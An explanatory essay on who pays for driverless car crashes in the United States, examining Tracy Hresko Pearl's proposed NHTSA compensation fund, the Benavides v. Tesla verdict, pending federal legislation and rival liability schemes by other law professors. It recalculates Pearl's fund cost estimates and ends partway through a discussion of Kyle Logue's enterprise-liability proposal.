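# Tracy Hresko Pearl and the debate over who pays for driverless car crashes

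## Who pays when no one is driving, and where Pearl enters the debate

When a car injures someone in the United States, the injured person usually gets money by showing that a driver was careless, and the driver's insurer usually pays. An autonomous vehicle, which drives itself within its operating conditions without needing a human to watch or take over, has no driver who could have been careless. Tracy Hresko Pearl, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, suggested in 2019 that a federal fund should pay victims of these crashes without proof of fault, and other scholars have proposed different ways to make manufacturers pay. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, so victims still depend on law that courts and legislatures developed for human drivers and defective products.

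### How much of the driving the car does

SAE International, a professional association of automotive engineers, devised a six-level scale of driving automation, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, adopted in 2016. At Level 0, the human does all the driving, though the car may have features such as blind-spot warnings. A Level 1 car assists with either speed or steering, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 car, such as a Tesla using Autopilot, handles both together, but the human has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human attention within a limited area or set of conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere, but nobody sells one yet.

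Below, "semi-autonomous" refers to Level 2 cars and "autonomous" to Levels 4 and 5. Level 3 falls between them, and both the manufacturer and the driver may be liable if the car signals too late or the human reacts too slowly. The law firm overview Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for this reason.

### Ways of making someone pay

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Most crash suits are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The victim must prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and how much harm resulted. Negligence is easy to prove when, for example, a driver runs a red light while texting.

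Take the driver away and the claim usually moves to product liability, a manufacturer's or seller's liability for injuries that a defect causes. The law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as one sensor that left the factory with bad wiring.
- A design defect is present in every copy, such as software that cannot predict when a pedestrian will step off the kerb.
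- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger, for instance that the system loses its lane where the markings have faded.

Some of this is strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness. If a new car's brakes fail because of a bad weld, the manufacturer pays even if its inspectors did everything right. Strict liability doesn't settle the driverless case, because the victim still has to prove a defect. An expert can show a court a bad weld, but with driving software the argument is often about whether a better design was available. That comes close to asking what a sensible engineer would have done, which is much like a negligence test. A car can also hit someone without being defective, as when a child runs out from between two parked vans and no braking system on the market could have stopped in time.

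Other rules don't require proof of a defect. No-fault compensation pays an injured person without proof that anyone was to blame. Minnesota, for example, requires car insurance to include $40,000 of "personal injury protection", so a driver who slides off an icy road and breaks an arm can claim on her own policy, even if she was driving too fast. Enterprise liability makes a business pay for injuries its activity causes, even if it wasn't at fault and its product wasn't defective. Under this rule, a robotaxi company would pay for the injuries of the child who ran out between the vans.

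### What the victim of a driverless crash can rely on in 2026

No federal fund compensates victims of these crashes, and no federal statute sets out who is liable for them. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and investigates some of them, but Greenberg Traurig notes that the agency leaves the allocation of fault to the courts and the states. Claims therefore depend on ordinary state tort law and whatever insurance the state requires.

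Insurance rules vary widely by state. Tenley Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a survey for the Connecticut legislature, counted 38 states whose laws specifically address liability coverage for operating or testing autonomous vehicles. Nineteen of them require the same coverage as for an ordinary car. In Arizona that is $25,000 for one injured person and $50,000 for everyone hurt in the crash, though large fleets carry far more. California requires at least $5 million, and no state sets its minimum above $10 million. But liability insurance pays only for injuries for which the policyholder is legally responsible, so a $5 million policy provides money to collect without reducing what the victim must prove to collect it.

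Who pays therefore depends largely on what responsibility each company chooses to accept. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, describes Waymo as taking responsibility for its driving system in every city where it operates, including those where Uber manages the fleet. Mercedes-Benz executives seemed to promise something similar in 2022 for Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system. But the subscription terms left drivers responsible for their own actions and limited the company's liability for both negligence and product defects.

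Changing Lanes credits Waymo's policy for the company never having lost a verdict as large as the one Tesla lost. Waymo's safety record may also help explain this. The company reports 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same cities, over 170.7 million driverless miles, and fewer serious crashes should mean fewer serious lawsuits. Waymo adopted the policy voluntarily and can withdraw it. The newsletter wants states to make accepting full liability a condition of the operating permit, but no state has done so.

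California has gone furthest in treating the company as the driver, though only for traffic offences. Under Assembly Bill 1777, in effect since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car make an illegal U-turn or pass a stopped school bus can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator. The state considers these notices when making decisions on permits. The law also requires companies to provide a hotline for emergency services and to be able to move vehicles out of an area within two minutes of a request. A notice might help an injured person show that the car broke a traffic rule, but it doesn't entitle them to any money.

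### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict in this area concerns a semi-autonomous car that had a driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

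In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee's share of the compensatory damages was about $86 million, which hardly any private motorist could pay.

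Much of the dispute was about what Tesla had led drivers to expect. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a Marquette University Law School blog post on the ruling that sent the case to trial, cites a staged 2016 Tesla video with the claim that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". According to the post, the underlying question of how far a company must go to make its product foolproof is an old one in product liability.

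Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief on its side in July. They want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory award, which would be roughly $130 million based on Tesla's share. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, since the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), object to any duty to fit safety features that are not yet standard in the industry.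 The appeal was still pending in August 2026. Tesla has settled at least one other suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), but settlements set no precedent for later victims to use.

The award helps someone hit by a car with no driver less than its size suggests. Tesla's liability rested partly on what it had told drivers about Autopilot, and a pedestrian struck by a robotaxi has not relied on anyone's advertising. There would also be no driver like McGee to take two thirds of the blame. The whole claim would depend on whether the software was defective or the company was careless in running it.

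The case better illustrates how hard such a claim is to prove. The verdict came more than six years after the crash. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In a driverless crash the company would hold even more of the evidence, since there may be no one in the car who saw what happened.

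### What Congress is considering

The main federal bill is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which could be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument with evidence that their driving system is safe. Bilirakis's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), the version that went to a vote in February, would also create a national repository of crash data. The bill would preempt, or displace, state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported.

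It would not address who pays. Greenberg Traurig read it as creating no new liability rules and still allowing victims to sue a manufacturer that has complied with every federal requirement.

The bill cleared a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, with Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrawing her sponsorship and voting no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that the full Energy and Commerce Committee could not agree on the bill and in May sent forward a broader motor vehicle bill with no major provisions on autonomous vehicles. Another committee approved a framework for autonomous trucks and buses, by 62 votes to 2, as part of a five-year highway bill. In July, Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported that the highway bill would not reach the House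 floor before the August recess. By then the Trump administration was working on its own rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These bills and rules are meant to prevent crashes, and compensation for people hurt in them is still left to the states.

### Pearl's other writing on vehicles

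Pearl was interested in compensation funds well before she wrote about cars. Her CV of May 2025 lists a 2006–07 article on the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks and a seminar on victim compensation that she taught in 2013. Her 2019 proposal is part of a run of articles on automated vehicles in which she becomes noticeably less confident over time about what lawmakers can usefully do.

The first is Pearl's complaint, in *Fast & Furious* (2017), about state laws that require a human "operator" or a means for a human to override the system. She thought such laws imposed unwarranted liability on people who were not really driving, and might encourage them to take the controls when the car would have done better alone. She assumed that fully autonomous cars are far safer than human drivers, which in 2017 was mostly a forecast. Waymo's figures now support that assumption for its own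 cars, but Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 15 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by March 2026. Changing Lanes puts that at about four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

Pearl wanted more law for semi-autonomous cars. In *Hands on the Wheel* (2018), she pointed out that federal policy concentrated on highly automated cars that consumers could not yet buy. It did almost nothing about the Level 2 cars already on the road, whose owners were posting videos of themselves asleep or playing games at highway speed. She called for federal approval before such cars go on sale, mandatory systems that warn inattentive drivers, and "truth in naming". She also said states should require training for buyers and forbid tampering with the monitoring equipment. The article appeared the summer before the Key Largo crash, and it describes rather well that kind of crash, in which a driver trusts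 a system because it works very well most of the time.

A year after proposing the fund, Pearl came close to having second thoughts in *Hands Off the Wheel* (2020), which examined how cars replaced horses. New York mobs stoned automobiles at least thirteen times in 1904, yet by 1912 the city had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages. She concluded that product bans, lawsuits, and restrictions on where and when people could use a technology all mattered less than cost, convenience and what consumers wanted. She predicted that the same forces would eventually remove human-driven cars from American roads.

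She cited her own proposals, including the fund, as examples of legal scholars' habit of answering every new technology with a new law, and suggested that changes in the insurance market and in consumer behaviour would solve many of the problems those scholars foresee. She did not withdraw the fund, but a reader who accepts the 2020 article has some reason to ask whether the fund proposed in the 2019 article is necessary. One answer is that her history explains how a technology spreads, and cars spread successfully even though a great many injured people were left to fend for themselves.

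By 2024 Pearl was arguing for industry self-regulation because government rules may never catch up with the technology. One of her models was the American amusement park industry, which has a good safety record under patchy regulation because it writes and shares its own standards. The other was Hollywood's film ratings, which most Americans understand and trust. A crash involving one company's driverless car damages confidence in every company's cars, so each company has a stake in its rivals' safety. Clear safety ratings could also win over a sceptical public.

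That plan depends on companies being open about their failures. According to Changing Lanes, Tesla is the only major operator that redacts the entire narrative in the robotaxi crash reports it files with NHTSA. Even if the plan worked, safety ratings would not pay anyone's hospital bill, so the question behind the fund, who pays for injuries, would remain. Pearl has since returned to the subject of human drivers. In May 2025 she was working on a paper called *The Automation Illusion*, about driver assistance, human perception and negligence.

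## How Pearl's compensation fund would work

In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), Pearl started from the drawbacks of lawsuits for injured people. Litigation usually takes years, and plaintiffs who win often keep only about half of what the defendant pays, sometimes as little as 30%. She expected driverless cases to be worse than average because the questions are new and both sides would have to work through complicated technical evidence.

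She also thought courts might need decades to adapt negligence and product liability to driverless cars. She quotes the example of a Mercedes that relies on hypothetical Google location software, misjudges its position and hits a barrier near an exit. A court would have to decide whether to blame Mercedes, Google or the person in the car who failed to correct the mistake. Until judges settled such questions, she expected inconsistent rulings and some verdicts that made no sense.

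Pearl worried most about delays to driverless cars. A manufacturer that can't predict its liability may postpone a launch or raise its prices, and insurers may refuse to cover it. Similarly, the cost of liability insurance drove some American biotechnology firms out of business in the 1980s. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, delaying them means more people die in crashes. She therefore proposed the fund as a "stop-gap" that would give courts "breathing room", though she thought it could become permanent if victims liked it.

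Courts might not use the extra time well, because they develop the law by deciding cases, and a popular fund would take most of those cases away. The delay Pearl feared also hasn't stopped the largest operator, Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with no fund to protect it. The carmakers that retreated from Level 3 because of liability are better evidence for her worry, but her fund would not cover Level 3.

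### Four kinds of fund

Pearl sorted American compensation funds into four types, mainly by who runs them and who pays. Charitable funds share out donations. After the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, for example, the Hokie Spirit Memorial Fund paid $180,000 to each of the 32 bereaved families. She quickly ruled this type out because donations couldn't fund a national scheme for car crashes.

The only private fund Pearl found was the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which BP set up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP committed $20 billion and paid out more than $6.2 billion on over 220,000 claims. Claimants complained of delays of months, but a lawsuit would probably have taken years. The problem was that a company responsible for the spill had hired the person who decided what its victims would get. Pearl expected the public to distrust a private fund for driverless cars, whether each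 manufacturer ran its own or competitors ran one together.

In a public fund, the government pays at least part of the compensation. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks because it feared that lawsuits would ruin the airlines. The fund's special master, Kenneth Feinberg, had unlimited money and 120 days to decide each claim, and no court could review his decisions. Pearl saw no comparable emergency in the car market, so she saw little reason for the government to pay.

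That left the type she called quasi-judicial, in which a court or agency runs the fund and a tax or fine on some activity pays for it. Her model was the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP). Congress created it in the 1980s after lawsuits had nearly ruined several vaccine makers and they had threatened to stop production. A small tax on each dose pays for it. An injured person files a petition with the Court of Federal Claims, and a special master decides it. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time after the injection, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the person has to prove causation.

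Pearl wanted NHTSA to run her fund instead of a court, because judges are unlikely to know much about autonomous vehicles.

### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist hidden by a badly parked van. She breaks her leg, has $40,000 in medical bills and loses $10,000 in wages.

Pearl would require every victim to file a claim with the fund before going to court. The claim would be a simple form with medical records attached, and hiring a lawyer would be optional. The cyclist would not have to show that the company was careless or that its software was defective. NHTSA would make her an offer, which she could appeal within the agency. She could then take the money and give up her right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer, or she could refuse it and sue. Even if she took the money, she could still sue the van's driver.

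The award would cover the victim's medical bills and lost wages. Pearl would let the administrators decide how much, if anything, to pay for pain and suffering. She noted that the NVICP caps such payments at $250,000 and that the September 11th fund used the same figure as its standard award. The fund would not pay for the bicycle. Pearl excluded property damage because ordinary insurance usually covers it and the claims could overwhelm the fund.

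If the cyclist's own motor insurer had already paid $15,000 of her bills, it would recover that amount from her award. Normally, an insurer can sue the manufacturer to recover its money. Pearl thought that letting insurers keep this right would leave manufacturers as exposed to liability as before, but that abolishing it with nothing in return would raise premiums. She therefore proposed that the fund pay victims in full and let their insurers claim from the award. But a cap on payments for pain and suffering would leave some victims without full compensation even before their insurers claimed a share.

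The fund would cover only crashes of Level 4 and 5 vehicles. Pearl left out Levels 2 and 3 because human driver error is more likely to cause those crashes, and because the number of them could bankrupt the fund. It would therefore not cover crashes like the one in the Benavides case.

Pearl was less clear about crashes in which the autonomous vehicle did nothing wrong. If a human driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi and is hurt, a no-fault fund would seem to owe him money. Yet Pearl excluded semi-autonomous cars because she thought the fund should not pay for human drivers' mistakes. Such crashes would be common. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, a legal critique of such funds, noted that human drivers appeared to be mainly at fault in many of the crashes involving test vehicles. If the fund turned these drivers away, NHTSA would have to investigate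 who caused each crash, which would make claims slower and more like lawsuits.

Victims would also know the fund's offer before deciding whether to sue, so those with large losses and strong evidence would have the most reason to refuse it. Pearl cites research suggesting that more people choose a fund when it pays close to what they could win in court. A low cap on payments for pain and suffering would save money, but it would lead some of the worst injured victims to sue, and manufacturers fear those lawsuits most.

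### What manufacturers would have to do

Manufacturers would join voluntarily. In return for fewer lawsuits, they would share data with NHTSA and change their designs when the agency told them to. NHTSA could require them to disclose every security weakness they found, for example, or to install a particular software patch by a deadline. Pearl preferred this to formal rule-making, which is slow, and to relying on companies' goodwill.

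NHTSA has collected crash reports without a fund since 2021, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its study. But companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo does, so no one can calculate crash rates for the others. If Congress set up Pearl's fund today, mileage would be an obvious thing to ask companies to report.

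People hit by the cars of a company that stayed out of the fund could only sue. A pedestrian's chance of being paid quickly would depend on whose car hit her. The companies least willing to share data, such as Tesla, would have the most reason to stay out. Pearl proposed taxing the sale of every autonomous vehicle, but she didn't explain whether companies outside the fund would owe the tax. If they did, they would have a much stronger reason to join.

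The buyer and the seller would each pay half the tax. Under the rival scheme proposed by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, manufacturers would finance the fund. The difference may be small in practice, since Pearl accepted that manufacturers would probably pass their half on to buyers through higher prices.

### What the fund would cost

Pearl based her estimate of the fund's cost on the roughly 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million crash injuries in the United States each year, at $1.4 million per death and about $7,000 per injury. She assumed that autonomous vehicles would cut both by 94% by removing human error. She estimated that 1,050 fatal crashes and 72,000 injury crashes a year would remain, costing the fund about $2 billion. She divided that cost by a forecast of 7.4 million autonomous vehicles sold a year by 2040 to get a tax of $270 per vehicle. With sales of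 2.5 million, the tax would be $800.

Pearl stressed that these estimates were very rough, but they also contain a mistake. A 94% cut in crashes would leave 2,100 fatal crashes and 144,000 injuries, and a bill of about $3.95 billion. Her figures fit a cut of 97%. She also gives 97% as the share of injury crashes that cause only mild or moderate injuries, so she may have mixed up the two numbers. A shorter conference version of *Compensation at the Crossroads* repeats the $2 billion figure.

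Pearl's 94% was a prediction that can now be compared with actual crash data. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of an expected 58. For crashes causing any injury, the reduction is 82%. IIHS independently found a similar 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. So Pearl's 94% looks about right for the worst crashes but too high for the far more common minor ones. The last column below uses her 94% for deaths and Waymo's 82% for injuries.

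| | Pearl's figures | With a 94% cut | With 94% fewer deaths and 82% fewer injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes a year | 1,050 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Injuries a year | 72,000 | 144,000 | 432,000 |
| Annual cost | $1.97 billion | $3.95 billion | $5.96 billion |
| Tax per vehicle, 7.4 million sold | $270 | $530 | $810 |
| Tax per vehicle, 2.5 million sold | $800 | $1,580 | $2,390 |

Waymo's results may not hold for the whole country. They exclude freeways, come from cities with little snow, and cover too few miles for the company to report deaths separately. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. Waymo's own reduction in crashes serious enough to report to the police varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco.

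Pearl also left out the cost of severe nonfatal injuries. Her $7,000 figure is an average for mild and moderate injuries, but she applied it to everyone who survived. If 3% of injuries are severe and autonomous vehicles prevent 94% of those, about 4,300 people a year would still suffer one. At an illustrative $500,000 each, these injuries would add more than $2 billion a year. She also didn't budget for pain and suffering or for running the fund.

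Her method also makes the tax look too high because it charges the crashes of an entire national fleet to the cars sold in a single year. In 2040 a large share of the cars on the road would still have human drivers, and the fund would not pay for crashes between them. A better measure is what each car would cost the fund over its life. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the $5.96 billion in the table plus about $2 billion for severe injuries comes to about a quarter of a cent per mile, or roughly $500 for a car that lasts 200,000 miles. The fund still looks affordable after these corrections.

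Deciding what to tax is harder. Pearl expected people to buy autonomous vehicles, but in 2026 most Level 4 cars on American roads are robotaxis, whose operators keep the cars and sell rides. A sales tax would collect money at most once per car, when the operator acquired it, and would charge the same for a taxi that runs all day as for a family car that sits in a garage. A tax on driverless miles would match the risk better. NHTSA could also set a higher rate for companies whose cars injure more people, which would help with the most common objection to compensation funds.

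### Objections to the fund

The objection is that a company has less reason to prevent injuries when someone else pays for them. Under a flat sales tax, a manufacturer of dangerous cars would pay no more per vehicle than one that made safe cars. Pearl replied that the data-sharing and design programme would greatly reduce this problem and might eliminate it, because NHTSA could find faults and insist on repairs.

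This would be difficult for NHTSA, which by Pearl's own account was struggling to keep up with the technology. The main penalty she proposed, expelling a company that refused to fix its cars, would also be awkward to use because people later injured by those cars would lose access to the fund. Victims' right to refuse the award and sue is probably the stronger protection, at least where the injuries are bad enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

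Lawsuits also uncover information, as the recovered crash data in the Benavides case showed. Pearl accepted that funds can keep such information hidden, but pointed out that lawsuits often do too. Many families sued after September 11 because they wanted the airlines to explain their security failures in public, but almost all of them settled. Her reply is fair, though her programme would send manufacturers' data to NHTSA without any requirement to publish it.

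Pearl also acknowledged that many victims want someone to listen to them. She had written about this years earlier in her article on the September 11th fund, which made almost no provision for hearings. Surprisingly, her own fund offers victims a form and an internal appeal but no hearing. To be heard, they would have to turn down the quick payment and go to court. An optional hearing before an NHTSA official would cost much less than a trial.

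Johnson objected to the whole idea of a compensation fund. He counted Pearl among the supporters of a "virtually exclusive" fund, meaning one that would replace most lawsuits. Several of his criticisms are about people being unable to sue, which takes away their choice of how to pursue a claim and the public's chance to take part through juries. Those criticisms do not apply to Pearl's fund, since crash victims could refuse its award and go to court.

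Johnson's doubts about a flood of litigation do apply to Pearl's fund. Courts allow people to sue as a group only when their claims have enough in common, and car crashes differ in the weather, the road, the software and what the injured person was doing. Crash injuries also usually show up at once, unlike asbestos diseases, so companies don't face future claims from people who don't yet know they were harmed. Johnson recalled that lawyers once prepared for nanotechnology to become "the next asbestos", but that few if any claims followed. If he is right, makers of autonomous vehicles don't need rescuing as vaccine makers did.

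The difficulty of bringing group claims reassures manufacturers but hurts victims. Someone with a $7,000 injury who can't join a group claim would have to pay the full cost of software experts, and few lawyers would take the case. Johnson's argument weakens Pearl's claim that the industry needs protection, but not her argument that lawsuits are slow and expensive. The fund makes more sense as a way to pay people whose claims are too small to litigate than as a way to protect manufacturers.

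Johnson extended one criticism to voluntary funds that give victims strong incentives to use them. He argued that such a fund means accepting that some injuries will happen and paying for them afterwards, when the law should be pressing companies to prevent them. He was especially concerned about people who share the road with autonomous vehicles but can't afford them or don't want them. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, which addresses part of his concern because people who never ride in its cars benefit too. But that figure doesn't show whether Pearl's fund would press companies to prevent injuries, which depends on how strictly NHTSA would enforce her conditions.

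He also thought the NVICP was the wrong model. Most people get vaccinated, so the risk falls largely on those who benefit. Regulators also examine vaccines closely before approving them, whereas federal safety rules specific to autonomous vehicles were voluntary when he wrote. Vaccine makers had thin profit margins and had already lost large jury verdicts, but nobody had yet won a negligence or strict liability verdict against an autonomous vehicle maker.

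Pearl admitted that the vaccine programme had shortcomings but thought it had a better record than most funds. She cited the more than 12,000 claims people had filed in three decades as evidence that it had at least partly met its goals. That is weak evidence, because people injured by a covered vaccine have to file a claim before they can sue. The number doesn't show how long they waited, how many received money or how hard the government contested their claims. She described the process as non-adversarial, but when an injury is not on the official table, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused it, which can involve experts arguing as they would in a trial. Her proposed fund has no equivalent of that table, so NHTSA would need another quick way to decide which crashes the fund covers.

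## The rival schemes of Smith, Geistfeld, Logue, and Abraham and Rabin

Suppose a driverless taxi turns right with the sun low behind the crossing and fails to detect a pedestrian who is crossing legally. She breaks her pelvis and loses $200,000, of which $130,000 is medical bills and $70,000 is lost wages. Nothing in the car was broken, and the company's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. If the company had joined Pearl's fund, NHTSA would offer her the $200,000, perhaps with something for pain and suffering, and she could refuse the offer and sue. Of the proposals by other law professors, some would leave her to the courts and one would take away nearly all of her right to sue.

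### Leaving liability to the courts

In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina distinguished two meanings of the "liability problem". One is a research question about how courts will, and should, apply product liability to driverless cars. The other is an obstacle to remove before anyone can sell the cars, which is closer to how Pearl saw it. Smith thought the first called for "exploration rather than legislation", at least initially.

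Smith expected product liability law to cope with driverless cars. They should crash less, so the total cost of crashes should fall. But because software makes the driving decisions, manufacturers will be responsible for a larger share of the crashes that remain. Smith called this "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". As an invented example, suppose crashes cost $100 billion a year and manufacturers pay 5% of that, or $5 billion. If automation cut the total to $20 billion and raised their share to 60%, they would pay $12 billion, more than twice as much as before. Smith's own estimates, which he admitted were rough, suggested that the industry's costs would be large but not extraordinary.

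He also distinguished the size of a company's liability from uncertainty about that size. A manufacturer that expects to pay $1,000 per car can add that to the price, but one that can't tell whether it will pay $1,000 or $20,000 doesn't know how much to add, which leads to the delays that Pearl feared. Smith suggested selling rides instead of cars, because a taxi company can spread the cost over many trips and has a steadier income for paying claims. The American industry has largely developed this way. Its leading robotaxi company was providing over 400,000 trips a week when Smith and Wansley described the market in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2025).

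The pedestrian would have to sue, probably for a design defect, and her experts would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have detected her against the low sun. That is much harder than proving that a human driver failed to look. But if a human driver with Arizona's minimum insurance had hit her, she might have collected only $25,000. Abraham and Rabin write in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) that victims almost never pursue a driver's personal assets. A robotaxi company could pay the whole $200,000, plus damages for pain. So the move to product liability might help some badly injured people, if they can prove their case.

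Even then, lawyers and experts would take a large share. If she kept half of what the company paid, which Pearl described as common, she would need an award of $400,000 to end up with $200,000. Abraham and Rabin cite an older study in which legal fees consumed 45 cents of every dollar spent on car-injury suits, and an estimate that a true no-fault system would spend about seven cents on such costs. They also doubt that the idea of a "reasonable alternative design" will keep working for software that companies continually revise with new road data and may protect as a trade secret.

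Smith focuses more on the companies in his other work. *Publications*, a list of his writing, includes a 2014 article in which he argues that companies may owe more to the people their products endanger as they gain more information about those products and more control over them after sale. He ends a 2020 book chapter by discussing the trustworthiness of companies that deploy advanced technology, and his article *The Trustworthy Company* is forthcoming in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. Trustworthiness matters a good deal to the pedestrian, because the company would hold most of the evidence about why its car didn't detect her.

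In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Matthew Wansley are less patient than Smith was in 2017. They want governments to act on pollution, congestion, privacy and monopoly before robotaxi companies become too popular to regulate. They argue that some policies, including insurance minimums that reflect the true cost of injuries, are hard to impose on the 92% of American households that own a vehicle but easier to impose on a few fleets. Higher minimums wouldn't reduce what the pedestrian had to prove.

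### A safety test that would settle most claims

In his 2017 proposal, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, also wanted to keep state tort law, but he thought differences between states made liability too hard to predict. Courts in most states ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, while courts in some states ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. The same crash could therefore lead to different verdicts in neighbouring states.

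Geistfeld's solution relies on one operating system driving a whole fleet. A court can look at how often that system crashes over millions of miles, instead of having to work out what one person did on a particular day, as it does with a human driver. He argued that a manufacturer has met its duty to design a reasonably safe system if premarket tests show that its fleet drives at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles.

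The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers that even a properly working car will sometimes crash. It would do this by disclosing the model's risk-adjusted annual insurance premium. Buyers would probably learn more from seeing a $500 premium on one car and a $900 premium on another than from a page of small print.

Geistfeld wanted NHTSA to turn both requirements into federal rules. In most states, a company that followed the rules would also satisfy state tort law on those points, and in the others the rules would preempt claims that demanded something different. A company that broke them would face liability for negligence per se, meaning the violation itself counts as carelessness. In *Where Tech Meets Tort*, a survey of Geistfeld's approach, Pankey (2023) counts a third rule, compulsory software updates after sale. In Pankey's example, a car hits a black cat on a black road, and the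 manufacturer then updates all its other cars to avoid the same mistake.

Manufacturers would still be strictly liable for broken hardware and programming errors, and in most cases for hacking. They could also be liable for negligence if they designed their cars to protect passengers at the expense of people outside.

The pedestrian's claim would therefore depend on why the car missed her. If a faulty update had switched off the software that corrects for glare, the company would owe her full damages. If the system had passed the test and worked as designed but still couldn't see her, the company would owe her nothing, and she or her own insurers would bear the $200,000. Her lawyers would call the failure a programming error, so some of the litigation Geistfeld hoped to avoid would return as disputes over what counts as a programming error. The warning wouldn't help her either, since it is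 meant for people buying the car.

Abraham and Rabin think the test is too easy. Courts don't excuse a badly designed chainsaw guard just because it is twice as safe as no guard, and Abraham and Rabin see no reason to judge a driverless car against the human drivers it replaces. Waymo's figures support their view. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so their crash rate could almost triple and still be half the human rate. Geistfeld meant the test only for a transitional period and expected a different one once autonomous vehicles became normal.

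The test would also be hard to apply because deaths are rare. On Smith's figures for American road deaths, a company's cars would have to drive roughly 500 million miles without a death for it to be 95% confident that they were twice as safe as human drivers. That is nearly twice as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. NHTSA would have to base a premarket test on injuries or minor crashes, which are common enough to measure over fewer miles, and then decide which roads and weather to include.

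NHTSA may not be up to the job. Abraham and Rabin cite a 2015 audit, conducted after General Motors recalled faulty ignition switches, which found that the agency's defect investigators lacked adequate training in statistics. Pankey likes Geistfeld's plan but doubts that the agency will adopt anything so ambitious soon. Pearl's fund has the same weakness.

### Making carmakers pay for every crash

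Kyle Logue's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* (2019), published by the Cato Institute, proposes enterprise liability for all new cars, including those that humans drive. This liability would replace negligence suits against drivers, product liability suits against carmakers, and no-fault insurance. A victim would have to prove only that the injury arose from the use of a company's vehicle, which would avoid arguments about defects.

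The carmaker would pay for medical care, lost income and property damage, but probably nothing for pain and suffering. It would pay the pedestrian her $200,000, and would pay her the same amount if a drunk driver in an ordinary car had hit her.

Logue mainly argues that carmakers are in the best position to reduce the cost of crashes. Under present law, they have to guess what a court will consider reasonable. They may spend money on features that impress a jury but prevent few injuries if they expect juries to ask too much, or do no more than their competitors if they expect courts to follow industry custom. A carmaker that paid for every crash could decide more simply, fitting a $300 braking system whenever that saved it more than $300 in claims.

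The price of a car would also include the cost of crashes that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Health insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers now bear many of these costs, and they don't charge people more for driving badly. If an ordinary car caused $6,000 of losses over its life and a driverless car caused $1,200, the driverless car would gain a $4,800 price advantage without a subsidy.

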